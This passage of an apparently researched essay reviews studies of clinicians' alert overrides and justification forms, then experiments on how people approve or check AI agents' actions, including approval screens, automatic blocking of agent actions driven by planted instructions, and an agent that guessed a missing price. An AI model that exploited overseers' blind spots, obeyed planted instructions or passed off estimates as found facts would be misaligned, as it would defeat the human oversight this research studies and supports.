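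Some doctors apparently dismissed the alert and prescribed the drug later, so an override didn't necessarily mean that the doctor had ignored the advice. In the randomised trial of this alert, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw it received treatment in line with its recommendations, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors didn't.

Accepting an order was an equally poor guide to what doctors intended. After accepting orders from the alert, they signed only about a third of those to start the main recommended types of drug, and a smaller share of those to increase a dose. In four cases a doctor appears to have signed a prescription by mistake. One patient wrote to ask about a drug on their list that they had never taken, and the doctor replied that it might have been a misunderstanding. Default values in an agent's form have the same weakness as the alert's ticked boxes.

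### Whether the stated reasons are true

Counting the reasons clinicians entered can't show whether they were true, so Slight and colleagues checked them against patients' records for the 338 overrides they had judged appropriate. For "will monitor", they looked for an order for the relevant test within a set period, such as two weeks for the heart drug digoxin or three weeks for warfarin. For "already tolerated", they checked whether the patient had been on the newer drug long enough for it to build up fully in the body.

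| Reason entered | Overrides checked | Supported by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| Other, with the text box left blank | 80 | 70 (88%) had a possible reason in the notes |

Clinicians who left the override reason blank often had a good reason for overriding the alert, but those who entered "will monitor" usually didn't follow through. An auditor who counted blanks as failures and accepted "will monitor" as satisfactory would therefore have ranked these clinicians' decisions inaccurately.

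The 88% is generous, because a reviewer who searches a long record for a possible justification will often find one. In 47 of the 80 cases, the patient had already received both drugs together. The 36% could be too low, because patients may also have had tests outside this group of hospitals. Still, the alert let clinicians order tests on the spot, so forgetting is a weaker excuse.

In this one study, reasons about the past, such as "already tolerated", proved true more often than promises, such as "will monitor". The tests for the two kinds of claim were not equally strict, but the pattern makes sense. "Already tolerated" is true or false when the clinician clicks it, while "will monitor" becomes true only if somebody remembers to act after the alert window has closed.

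*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that at a hospital in Medina, "will monitor" accounted for 33% of override reasons and "will adjust the dose" for another 27.1%. If clinicians there followed through as rarely as those in Boston, a large share of the recorded reasons described precautions that nobody took.

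Wright and colleagues recommend replacing such promises with actions. An alert about warfarin, for example, could let the clinician order the blood test from the same window. Only one of their ten organisations had done this, and only for a few interactions. They also found menu options such as "defer to pharmacist", which didn't necessarily notify the pharmacist.

An agent's request may contain a similar promise, such as "I will back up the folder before deleting anything". Software could block the deletion until the backup exists, so the overseer would not have to rely on the agent to keep its promise.

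### Haste, poor lists and gaming

Clinicians may enter a false or empty reason because they are in a hurry, because the list lacks the true reason, or because they deliberately choose an entry that looks good. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

Two small experiments show that the list of reasons offered affects what clinicians enter. In *Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts* (Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2015), 22 clinicians used both a general list and one tailored to the type of alert, in random order. Over 1,829 alerts, the tailored list produced significantly more reasons that fitted the alert, but it did not significantly change the rate of nonsense entries. This is what we would expect if poor options caused most of the misfits and haste caused most of the nonsense, although a study with so few clinicians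 could have missed a modest change in the nonsense rate.

Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, compared a menu with free text for entering override reasons. Twenty prescribers worked through simulated cases with both designs, and gave significantly more clinically appropriate reasons with the menu. They also rated it more efficient. The new design also changed the timing and navigation of the prompt, so the menu may not account for all of the improvement. Three prescribers at first thought that the new design didn't allow overrides.

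These are the best results for structured reasons in the alert literature, but both experiments measured whether a reason suited the alert, not whether it was true. "Will monitor" is a suitable reason for overriding a drug-interaction alert, for example, but clinicians in Boston who entered it did the monitoring about a third of the time. A good menu can therefore lead clinicians to enter more suitable reasons without making those reasons more likely to be true.

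Haste is harder to fix by adding a response field. At Duke, alerts that required clinicians to pick or type a reply stayed open for a median of 7.1 seconds in hospital, compared with just over two seconds for those that needed a single click. Clinicians may have spent some of the extra five seconds thinking, but finding and clicking an option also takes time. Trials of alerts that are harder to dismiss give better evidence on whether the extra effort changes decisions.

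Typing "CCCC" to get past a text box games the field but deceives nobody. A false "will monitor" is more harmful because a pharmacist may believe it and not phone the prescriber. Clinicians may also have a motive to choose it. Wright and colleagues note that hospitals collect reasons partly as evidence in case of a malpractice claim, and "will monitor" looks better in court than "other". But the records don't show whether a clinician who entered "will monitor" and then didn't do so was lying, in a hurry or forgetful. Slight and colleagues could say only that some clinicians may have picked a reason at random to proceed.

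Clinicians also have less reason to lie in response to alerts than on many other forms, because the software accepts any answer. If a form approved a scan only for certain symptoms, a doctor who wanted the scan would have a reason to enter one of them even if the patient didn't have it. An agent's permission request is more like the scan form, since approval may depend on what the agent enters. Alert records are good evidence that people fill in fields carelessly, but they probably understate how often to expect false answers when the answer decides the outcome.

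### Comments that reveal faulty alerts

Free text looks almost worthless in the Riyadh records, but at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, it exposed faults that had gone unnoticed. A student researcher reading override comments there found that some were strikingly angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then investigated whether the complaints were justified, in *Cranky comments* (2019).

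Of the 282 alert rules in use, 120 had at least 10 comments. Aaron read up to 50 comments for each of these and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if it had fired at least once when its own logic should have prevented it, and as improvable if it didn't account for an important fact in the chart. Aaron found 62 broken rules and another 13 improvable ones, together 27% of all the rules in use. The true figure could be higher, because Aaron didn't investigate rules with fewer than 10 comments.

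One broken rule warned that a patient on digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Clinicians objected that the patient had a recent, normal test. The rule misfired whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning the blood cells had burst) instead of a number. After the repair, the alert appeared 474 times a week, down from 977.

Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one called carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol under a slightly different class that the rule didn't include. A third rule called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops, and one clinician typed "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

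A menu could have captured part of this. Several organisations in Wright's study offered "inaccurate warning" or something similar, and designers could learn from a sudden rise in that entry that a rule needed attention, but not that the patient was using eye drops. Designers who had foreseen the eye-drop problem well enough to put it on a menu would have corrected the rule instead.

The comments were useful only once somebody read them. Clinicians had typed 36,369 comments on these 120 rules in under two years, in a field that hospitals typically keep for audits and don't monitor for faults. Aaron and colleagues tested ways to find the most revealing comments. Ranking rules by how often they attracted comments was no better than chance. Ranking them by the share of comments with words or punctuation that showed irritation did better, as 16 of the top 20 rules were faulty, compared with about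 12 expected in a random selection. A trained classifier found 17. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so the hospital group decided that staff could read them all, and it now emails them to the team responsible every day.

Language models make it easier to review override comments when a hospital has more than its staff can read. Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 in one year. For *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had two physicians and GPT-4, now an old model, separately summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five experts then rated the summaries without knowing their source. They scored GPT-4's higher for completeness (3.4 out of 5, against 2.7 for the physicians') and about the same for clarity, accuracy and usefulness. They found no invented content.

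The researchers didn't test whether the summaries led to better alerts. A summary can also lose important details. If a model grouped "cyclosporine is eye drops!" under "alert not relevant", the summary would leave out what was wrong with the alert and give no more information than a menu option. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by asking GPT-4 to list three to five original comments under each reason.

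Structured records can also show where to look for problems. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the Mayo Clinic's roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts caused nearly half of all overrides. One of the worst was a warning that nobody had verified a new patient's medications. Staff overrode it 99% of the time, partly because it appeared when physicians opened the task before pharmacists had finished their part.

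The counts couldn't explain every problem. Overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023, although nobody had changed its logic. The team had to interview the people who used it, and learned that the clinic had ended universal masking around that time. Approval counts could likewise reveal that an overseer keeps rejecting the same kind of request, but a typed refusal such as "that folder belongs to another team" could explain why.

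## Clinical trials and field studies that changed the form of a request

Override records show only how clinicians respond to the forms they already have. To learn how they would respond to a different form, researchers have to change the form and compare the responses. Several have done this with alerts, prescriptions and telephone calls, but most also changed something else, such as the advice on the screen or the training people received.

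### A typed justification that colleagues can read

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested three ways to reduce these prescriptions. They randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three interventions for 18 months.

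"Suggested alternatives" was a pop-up that offered other treatments. "Accountable justification" was a prompt for clinicians ordering an antibiotic to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, a note that they had given no justification appeared instead. "Peer comparison" was a monthly email telling clinicians whether they were among the "top performers", who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

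| Group | Unnecessary prescribing at start | At month 18 | Fall beyond the control group's, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | n/a |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

The justification prompt and the emails had statistically significant effects, but the suggested alternatives did not. Prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control practices. Without that comparison, the justification prompt would have seemed to lower prescribing by 18 points instead of seven. The evaluations of reminders in prescription software had no control group, so their results could be inflated in the same way.

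A smaller pilot of the same three interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found that none of them significantly affected the prescribing of clearly unnecessary antibiotics. All the clinicians had completed an educational module beforehand, and their overall rate of such prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, which left few unnecessary prescriptions for any one intervention to prevent.

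The pilot provides some evidence that gaming doesn't fully explain the fall in unnecessary prescribing. Doctors could have improved the figures by recording sinusitis instead of a cold, because whether an antibiotic counts as unnecessary depends on the recorded diagnosis. But prescribing across all respiratory visits fell from 38.7% to 24.2%, and relabelling the same prescriptions would have left that rate unchanged. Prescribing also fell for sinusitis and sore throats (from 50.3% to 44.7%) and for other respiratory diagnoses (from 40.2% to 25.3%).

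Accountable justification may have worked because clinicians had to think of a reason, because typing took effort, or because colleagues might read what they wrote. The trial by Meeker and colleagues had no group whose typed reasons stayed private, so it can't separate these explanations. Visibility probably mattered, since the peer comparison emails involved no typing and worked almost as well. A 2026 review of trials in children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, also found that accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone. In the Riyadh hospitals, where doctors could type almost anything to get past an alert, most of the reasons were meaningless.

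The trial measured whether the requirement changed the writer's decision, not whether the text helped a reader. It therefore better supports asking overseers to explain their approvals than asking agents to explain their requests. Agents may not worry, as overseers might, about what a colleague will think of a weak reason.

### An alert that clinicians could hardly dismiss

A clinician who saw the justification prompt could still prescribe the antibiotic. Brian Strom's group tested a much more restrictive alert, a "nearly hard stop", at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. It appeared when a clinician tried to prescribe warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to standard practice.

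A "desired response" meant that the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians gave this response to 111 of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the comparison group (13.5%).

The hospital's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the patients came to harm.

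If clinicians in the hard-stop group had responded as the comparison group did, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The alert therefore stopped about 85 additional orders and delayed treatment for four patients, or roughly one patient for every 21 of those orders. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 combinations would have caused serious bleeding, which the desired response rate doesn't measure.

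The desired response rate also counts every abandoned order as a success, so it has the same weakness as an unsafe approval rate reported alone. The four delayed treatments are the opposite kind of failure, in which legitimate actions didn't go ahead. The researchers found them only because they monitored patients as well as orders.

Such harm seems uncommon among alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. Besides the Philadelphia trial, the review mentions one other study with a worrying result. In that study, surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Both alerts discouraged a treatment that some patients needed.

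The Philadelphia alert differed from the others in how few responses it allowed. An approval screen that blocks a category of action outright would need a quick way to handle exceptions.

### Starting with the reason for treatment

In most prescribing software, the clinician enters the drug first, and giving the reason for it is optional. *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems* (Garabedian, Wright and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that reverses this order. The clinician enters the condition, such as gout, and the software lists drugs for it in green (suggested), yellow (alternative) or red (not recommended for this patient). Once the clinician picks a drug, the software fills in most of the remaining fields, including the dose and frequency.

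The researchers tested the prototype in a simulation with 32 clinicians and eight invented patients. Each clinician prescribed for four patients with the prototype and four with the commercial system they normally used. Two pharmacists then checked every order without knowing which system had produced it.

| | Prototype | Commercial systems |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with an error | 7 of 128 (5.5%) | 38 of 128 (29.7%) |
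| Average time per patient | 1.8 minutes | 3.4 and 2.9 minutes |
| Orders that stated the reason | 100% | 61% and 62% |

The figures for stated reasons exclude a gonorrhoea case, where a clinician might prefer to keep the reason off the label. The instructions for all the other cases asked clinicians to include the reason, but with the commercial systems, where they had to type it or tick a box to do so, they left it out of nearly four orders in ten. A form that starts with the reason ensures that the pharmacist receives one.

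The drop in errors is harder to attribute to the form, because the prototype also recommended drugs and filled in doses, and the researchers had tailored both to the eight test patients. The errors included wrong doses, frequencies and durations, and missing parts of multi-drug treatments, all of which good defaults prevent. Clinicians using the prototype also looked things up elsewhere about half as often, because it already supplied much of what they needed. In a real hospital, some of these defaults would be wrong for the patient.

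Stating the reason should help most when two drugs have similar names. Hydroxyzine treats itching and hydralazine treats high blood pressure, so a pharmacist who sees "hydralazine, for itching" knows that something is wrong. Two of the eight cases tested for this kind of mix-up, but it happened once with the prototype and three times with the commercial systems, which is too few to show a difference. The experiment therefore shows that clinicians make fewer mistakes when software suggests the right prescription, but it doesn't show how much stating the reason contributes.

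Other studies of this approach have the same limitation. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, a review, describes a hospital study of antimicrobial orders for meningitis. Errors occurred in 19.8% of orders that used a ready-made sentence for meningitis and 43.2% of orders that did not. The sentence supplied content as well as structure, and the study was not randomized. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* (Feather, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation test of a newer tool that also calculates the dose.

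### A fixed order for telephone calls

A junior clinician phoning a senior colleague for help is in a similar position to an agent that needs a decision. Many hospitals teach staff to make these calls in a fixed order known as SBAR, for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse might report that a patient is suddenly short of breath (situation) two days after a hip operation (background), that a blood clot is likely (assessment), and that the doctor should come now (recommendation). Callers use their own words within this order, so SBAR is close to a spoken version of a mixed request. SBAR is based on a US Navy technique, and *Telephone referral education, and evidence of retention and transfer after six-months* points out that hospitals have different needs from submarines.

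Randomised tests have had mixed results. Marshall, Harrison and Flanagan (2009) taught a version of SBAR to some final-year medical students. In a simulated telephone call, these students included more of the relevant facts and were clearer than untrained students. Joffe, Turley and colleagues (2013) gave nurses a problem-specific SBAR tool for phoning doctors after hours, and found no significant improvement in the information the nurses passed on. One possible reason for the difference is that working nurses already knew what a doctor would ask, so they had less to learn than students from a list of headings.

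Training may matter more than the headings themselves. *Effectiveness of SBAR-based simulation programs for nursing students*, a review, summarises a randomised trial by Breen and colleagues (2019) with 77 nursing and medical students in Ireland. One group took only a national online course. The other two also had 210 minutes of SBAR training, practised four cases with a partner and performed one with a facilitator. One of these two groups followed a standard simulation course, while the other used "proficiency-based progression", in which students have to reach a set standard before moving on. Students in the proficiency-based group were significantly more likely to make a proficient call, and they made fewer errors.

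Both simulation groups learned the same form, so the form can't explain the difference between them. The review also rated the trial's quality as weak. Like Marshall's group, Breen and colleagues scored what the caller said, not the senior's decision. A more complete call ought to lead to better decisions, but a trial would have to follow the case further to show that.

### Turning free-text directions into fields

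Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC system used a language model to turn prescribers' free-text directions into fields, and then turned the fields back into a sentence (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*). Normally, a technician retypes the prescriber's directions in a standard style, and a pharmacist checks the result. For example, "500 mg before procedure" might become "take one tablet by mouth before procedure", so that the patient doesn't have to work out how many tablets make 500 mg.

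MEDIC drafts this sentence for the technician. It first tidies the prescriber's wording with fixed rules. A small language model then picks out the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra information, such as "for pain". The software assembles these parts into a direction and checks them. It suggests nothing if the frequency is missing, a tablet has no dose, a part has two values, or the parts conflict with the pharmacy's drug database. It also compares what the technician types with the original, part by part, and flags any differences.

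Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two systems that wrote the direction straight from the prescriber's text. Human reviewers checked the output for 1,200 prescriptions and counted errors that could have reached the pharmacist. A model trained on 1.5 million pairs of original and corrected directions made 1.51 times as many errors as MEDIC. An early version of Claude, given ten examples, made 4.38 times as many as MEDIC. One of its errors added a bedtime dose of insulin that could have been fatal. Current models are far more capable, so the result for Claude is mainly of historical interest.

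MEDIC produced a direction for only about 80% of the prescriptions, and on those, the model trained on 1.5 million pairs made 58% as many errors as MEDIC. MEDIC did better overall because it produced no directions for the difficult prescriptions, while the other model wrote directions for those too, with misleadingly high confidence. Fields were useful here mainly because software can detect when one is empty or contradicts a database, and can then pass the case to a person.

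Pais and colleagues then used MEDIC in the working pharmacy, where it reduced near misses by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). A near miss is an error that somebody catches and sends back before it reaches the patient. The fall could mean that technicians made fewer errors or that pharmacists caught fewer of them, for example because a neat, standard sentence looked trustworthy. Rechecking directions that pharmacists had already approved would distinguish between the two.

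The live test measured the effect of adding AI. It did not test the effect of giving pharmacists fields instead of sentences, because MEDIC's final output was still a sentence. Pais and colleagues also excluded multi-line directions, which made up less than 2% of the total but are more prone to error. Even perfect transcription does not correct an error in the original prescription. Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024) similarly argue in *Using AI to improve medication safety* that reducing medication errors will take more than translating pharmacy language into plain English.

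### Colour-graded alerts in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a system that reviews clinicians' decisions during patient visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Each time the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, software sends the record so far to a language model (GPT-4o at the time). The model returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider.

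Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then continue without changing anything. The request is therefore mixed, with one structured field that determines how much attention the free text gets.

The designers changed the tool's form several times after watching clinicians use it. The earliest version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In a later version, alerts appeared just before the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Another version had no green tick to show that no alert was coming, so clinicians waited in case one appeared. These observations are useful, but Penda didn't compare the versions in a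 controlled experiment.

The controlled comparison was between clinicians with and without AI Consult, over 39,849 visits in early 2025. Doctors reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which group each visit belonged to. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reviewers saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may have been in note-taking. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report eight days later that they weren't feeling better (3.8% with AI Consult and 4.3% without). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

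A simple colour is easy to read, but it helps only if it matches the actual risk. Korom and colleagues checked this by comparing the final colour with the reviewers' judgments:

| Final colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours ranked visits correctly for diagnosis and treatment but were uninformative for tests. Even where the treatment was green, the reviewers found an error in a third of visits, so a clinician who took green to mean "no problems" would often have been wrong. The reviewers agreed only moderately well, which would tend to make the colours look less informative than they were.

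How clinicians responded to red alerts depended on more than the alerts' form. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was about the same for clinicians without AI Consult, whose alerts were recorded but not shown, so seeing the alerts initially made little difference. Penda then sped up the system, because replies had been arriving too late, and began coaching clinicians. It also told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues', much like the emails in the antibiotic trial. The rate fell to 20% for clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% for the others, although the alerts' colours and windows hadn't changed. The study doesn't show whether the speed or the coaching mattered more.

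Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed this with a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, with no extra incentives to use the system. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that AI Consult lowered the odds of treatment failure by 23%, but this was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase). They designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

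Patients did sometimes benefit. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer thought he had a cold. She got a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with a suggestion to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and how clinicians responded to them. The panel judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases.

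| Clinician's response to the red alert | Number of alerts | Response justified, according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Unlike many drug alerts, these were usually right, yet clinicians followed them fully only a fifth of the time. Clinicians who are tired of poor alerts, or rushed because patients are waiting, won't necessarily pay attention to better advice.

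The panel may have been too harsh. Its members saw only the written record and the AI's advice, while the clinician had also seen the patient and might have known, for example, that they couldn't afford a test. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but didn't have to explain why they disagreed with it. Korom and colleagues had the same problem interpreting the unresolved alerts in the earlier study. The colour left on the screen was the same whether a clinician hadn't seen the alert, hadn't read it, or had read it and rejected it for a good reason.

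## People approving agent actions: experiments, a survey and usage records

An agent's overseer judges the agent's plan, whereas the clinicians in Nairobi received an AI's comments on their own plans. A few researchers have now tested people in the overseer's position. The experiment most directly relevant to the form of a request compared the four approval screens from the auditor example.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. They don't report whether the assignment was random. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the 12 requests were harmless, and six would have broken a rule the user had set. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, and some ran to 12 steps.

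| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and event log added | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts arranged around the consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

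People refused slightly more legitimate requests on the fuller screens, but that explains little of the improvement. The gap between the approval rates for legitimate and unsafe requests grew from 37 points on the first screen to 62 on the last. Extra information accounted for 22.5 points of the 30.8-point fall in unsafe approvals, so adding the missing facts is a sensible first step in improving a bare approval prompt.

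Only the comparison between the last two screens tests the effect of arrangement. After adjusting for task type and length, request order, and differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The new arrangement probably helped, but it may have made no difference. If we treat the decisions as independent, an experiment would need about 450 unsafe requests per screen, nearly four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size.

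The evidence that the consequence screen saves time is a little stronger. People decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero (0.1 to 11.0 seconds). People took at least twice as long with either screen as with the short description, and they found both screens much more demanding.

Even a clear result wouldn't show which part of the consequence screen to copy, because the screen put the restriction first, stated the combined effect and linked that statement to the recorded events. The sentence about the attachment also saved the reader some reasoning. The log recorded separately that the agent had selected raw invoice rows and that it had written a file, so the reader had to connect the two. Similarly, in the trial of Green syndrome, doctors did better with a picture that saved them part of the calculation.

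### Where the consequence screen didn't help

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the consequence screen. Suppose an agent copies invoice rows into a spreadsheet, makes a chart from the spreadsheet, and pastes the chart into a report with its data still embedded. "The report was built from raw invoice rows" is true, but an overseer who sees only a chart may not understand how the rows could still be in the report. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing such a chain step by step. With only 30 decisions per screen, though, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the consequence screen.

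The volunteers also saw only correct statements about consequences, an advantage that real overseers would lack. In practice, software would have to work out the consequences from its records. The researchers tested their software on 120 points at which an agent was about to break a rule. It flagged 107, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. On 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and gave two "unknown" results. When some of the records were missing, its detection of violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 69 of 80 to 51 of 80.

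These errors could cancel out the benefit of the consequence screen. Suppose overseers approve 24.2% of the violations that the software flags, as the volunteers did, but trust the software enough to approve every violation it doesn't flag, which is 13 in 120. They would then approve 32.4% of violations overall, almost the same as with the plain log. Nobody would be quite that trusting, especially when the screen shows that evidence is missing, and the two figures come from tests with different scenarios. But the calculation shows why it matters how people respond to a wrong summary. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately false summaries but have not yet run one.

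When the software detects a violation, it can also block the action without asking anyone. Where an attacker had planted instructions, blocking reduced the number of runs with an unsafe effect from 52 of 120 to six for one small language model and from 58 to seven for another. With blocking, each model also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. An overseer's time may therefore be better spent on requests the software marks "unknown" than on those it can settle itself.

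### When unsafe requests are rare

Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe. Suppose instead that an overseer receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them unsafe, and that the approval rates for each screen stay the same.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved, of 20 | Legitimate requests refused, of 980 | Decisions correct | Time at the median pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 11.0 | 82 | 90.7% | 4.5 hours |
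| Exact details | 8.7 | 98 | 89.3% | 6.5 hours |
| Restriction and log | 6.5 | 123 | 87.1% | 10.7 hours |
| Consequence | 4.8 | 139 | 85.6% | 9.2 hours |

The consequence screen produced the most accurate decisions in the experiment but produces the least accurate here. It lets through about five unsafe requests, compared with 11 for the short description, but blocks about 139 legitimate ones, compared with 82. It makes more correct decisions than the short description only if at least 16% of requests are unsafe.

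Accuracy treats refusing a safe action and approving an unsafe one as equally bad, though. Replacing the short description with the consequence screen adds about nine refusals for each unsafe action it stops. That is worthwhile when the agent is sending confidential files, but not when it is deleting temporary ones. The change also adds almost five hours of reading. On every screen, only about one refusal in ten would stop something unsafe, so a user might soon lose patience with the process.

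The rates would probably change. People who meet one unsafe request in 50 are likely, like clinicians with alert fatigue, to start approving a larger share of both legitimate and unsafe requests. Nobody has tested these four screens with unsafe requests as rare as they would be in ordinary use.

### Ticked boxes and false confidence

Overseers also have to check work that an agent has finished. This differs from granting permission, but it raises the same question of how to present what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that tested displays for Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that can browse the web and run code. All the participants worked for a large technology company.

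The first study used the agent's normal display, a long log of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Most often, the agent hadn't found the price for a child and had estimated it, and only half of the participants in those cases noticed. In another task, the participant believed a log entry that listed three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two.

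The researchers then designed three shorter summaries. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another was a written explanation with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a box ticked for each one the agent had satisfied. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum memberships didn't want to bring guests.

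| Summary | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Correct outputs judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

This ranking is weak evidence. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the errors in the third group may have been easier to find. The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. People also spent about a third longer on the requirements and went back to the full log more often.

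When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it can show that the agent looked up a price but not that it read the wrong one. But participants also got lost when a summary gave too little detail about the process. One said the context in the requirements list was "very torn apart". Clinicians make a similar complaint about records split across many boxes.

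For the last study, the researchers put the requirements and assumptions beside the full log and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this display and others with the ordinary log. They were right in 37 of 48 judgments (77.1%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the log. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each kind of decision imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two additional correct decisions came from accepting right answers.

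People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display, although this estimate is uncertain. The effect on their confidence is more worrying:

| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary log, people felt less confident when they had missed an error, which might lead an overseer to look again or ask a colleague. With the new display, they felt as confident about the wrong answers they accepted as about the right ones. The averages for wrong answers come from only 11 decisions per display, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

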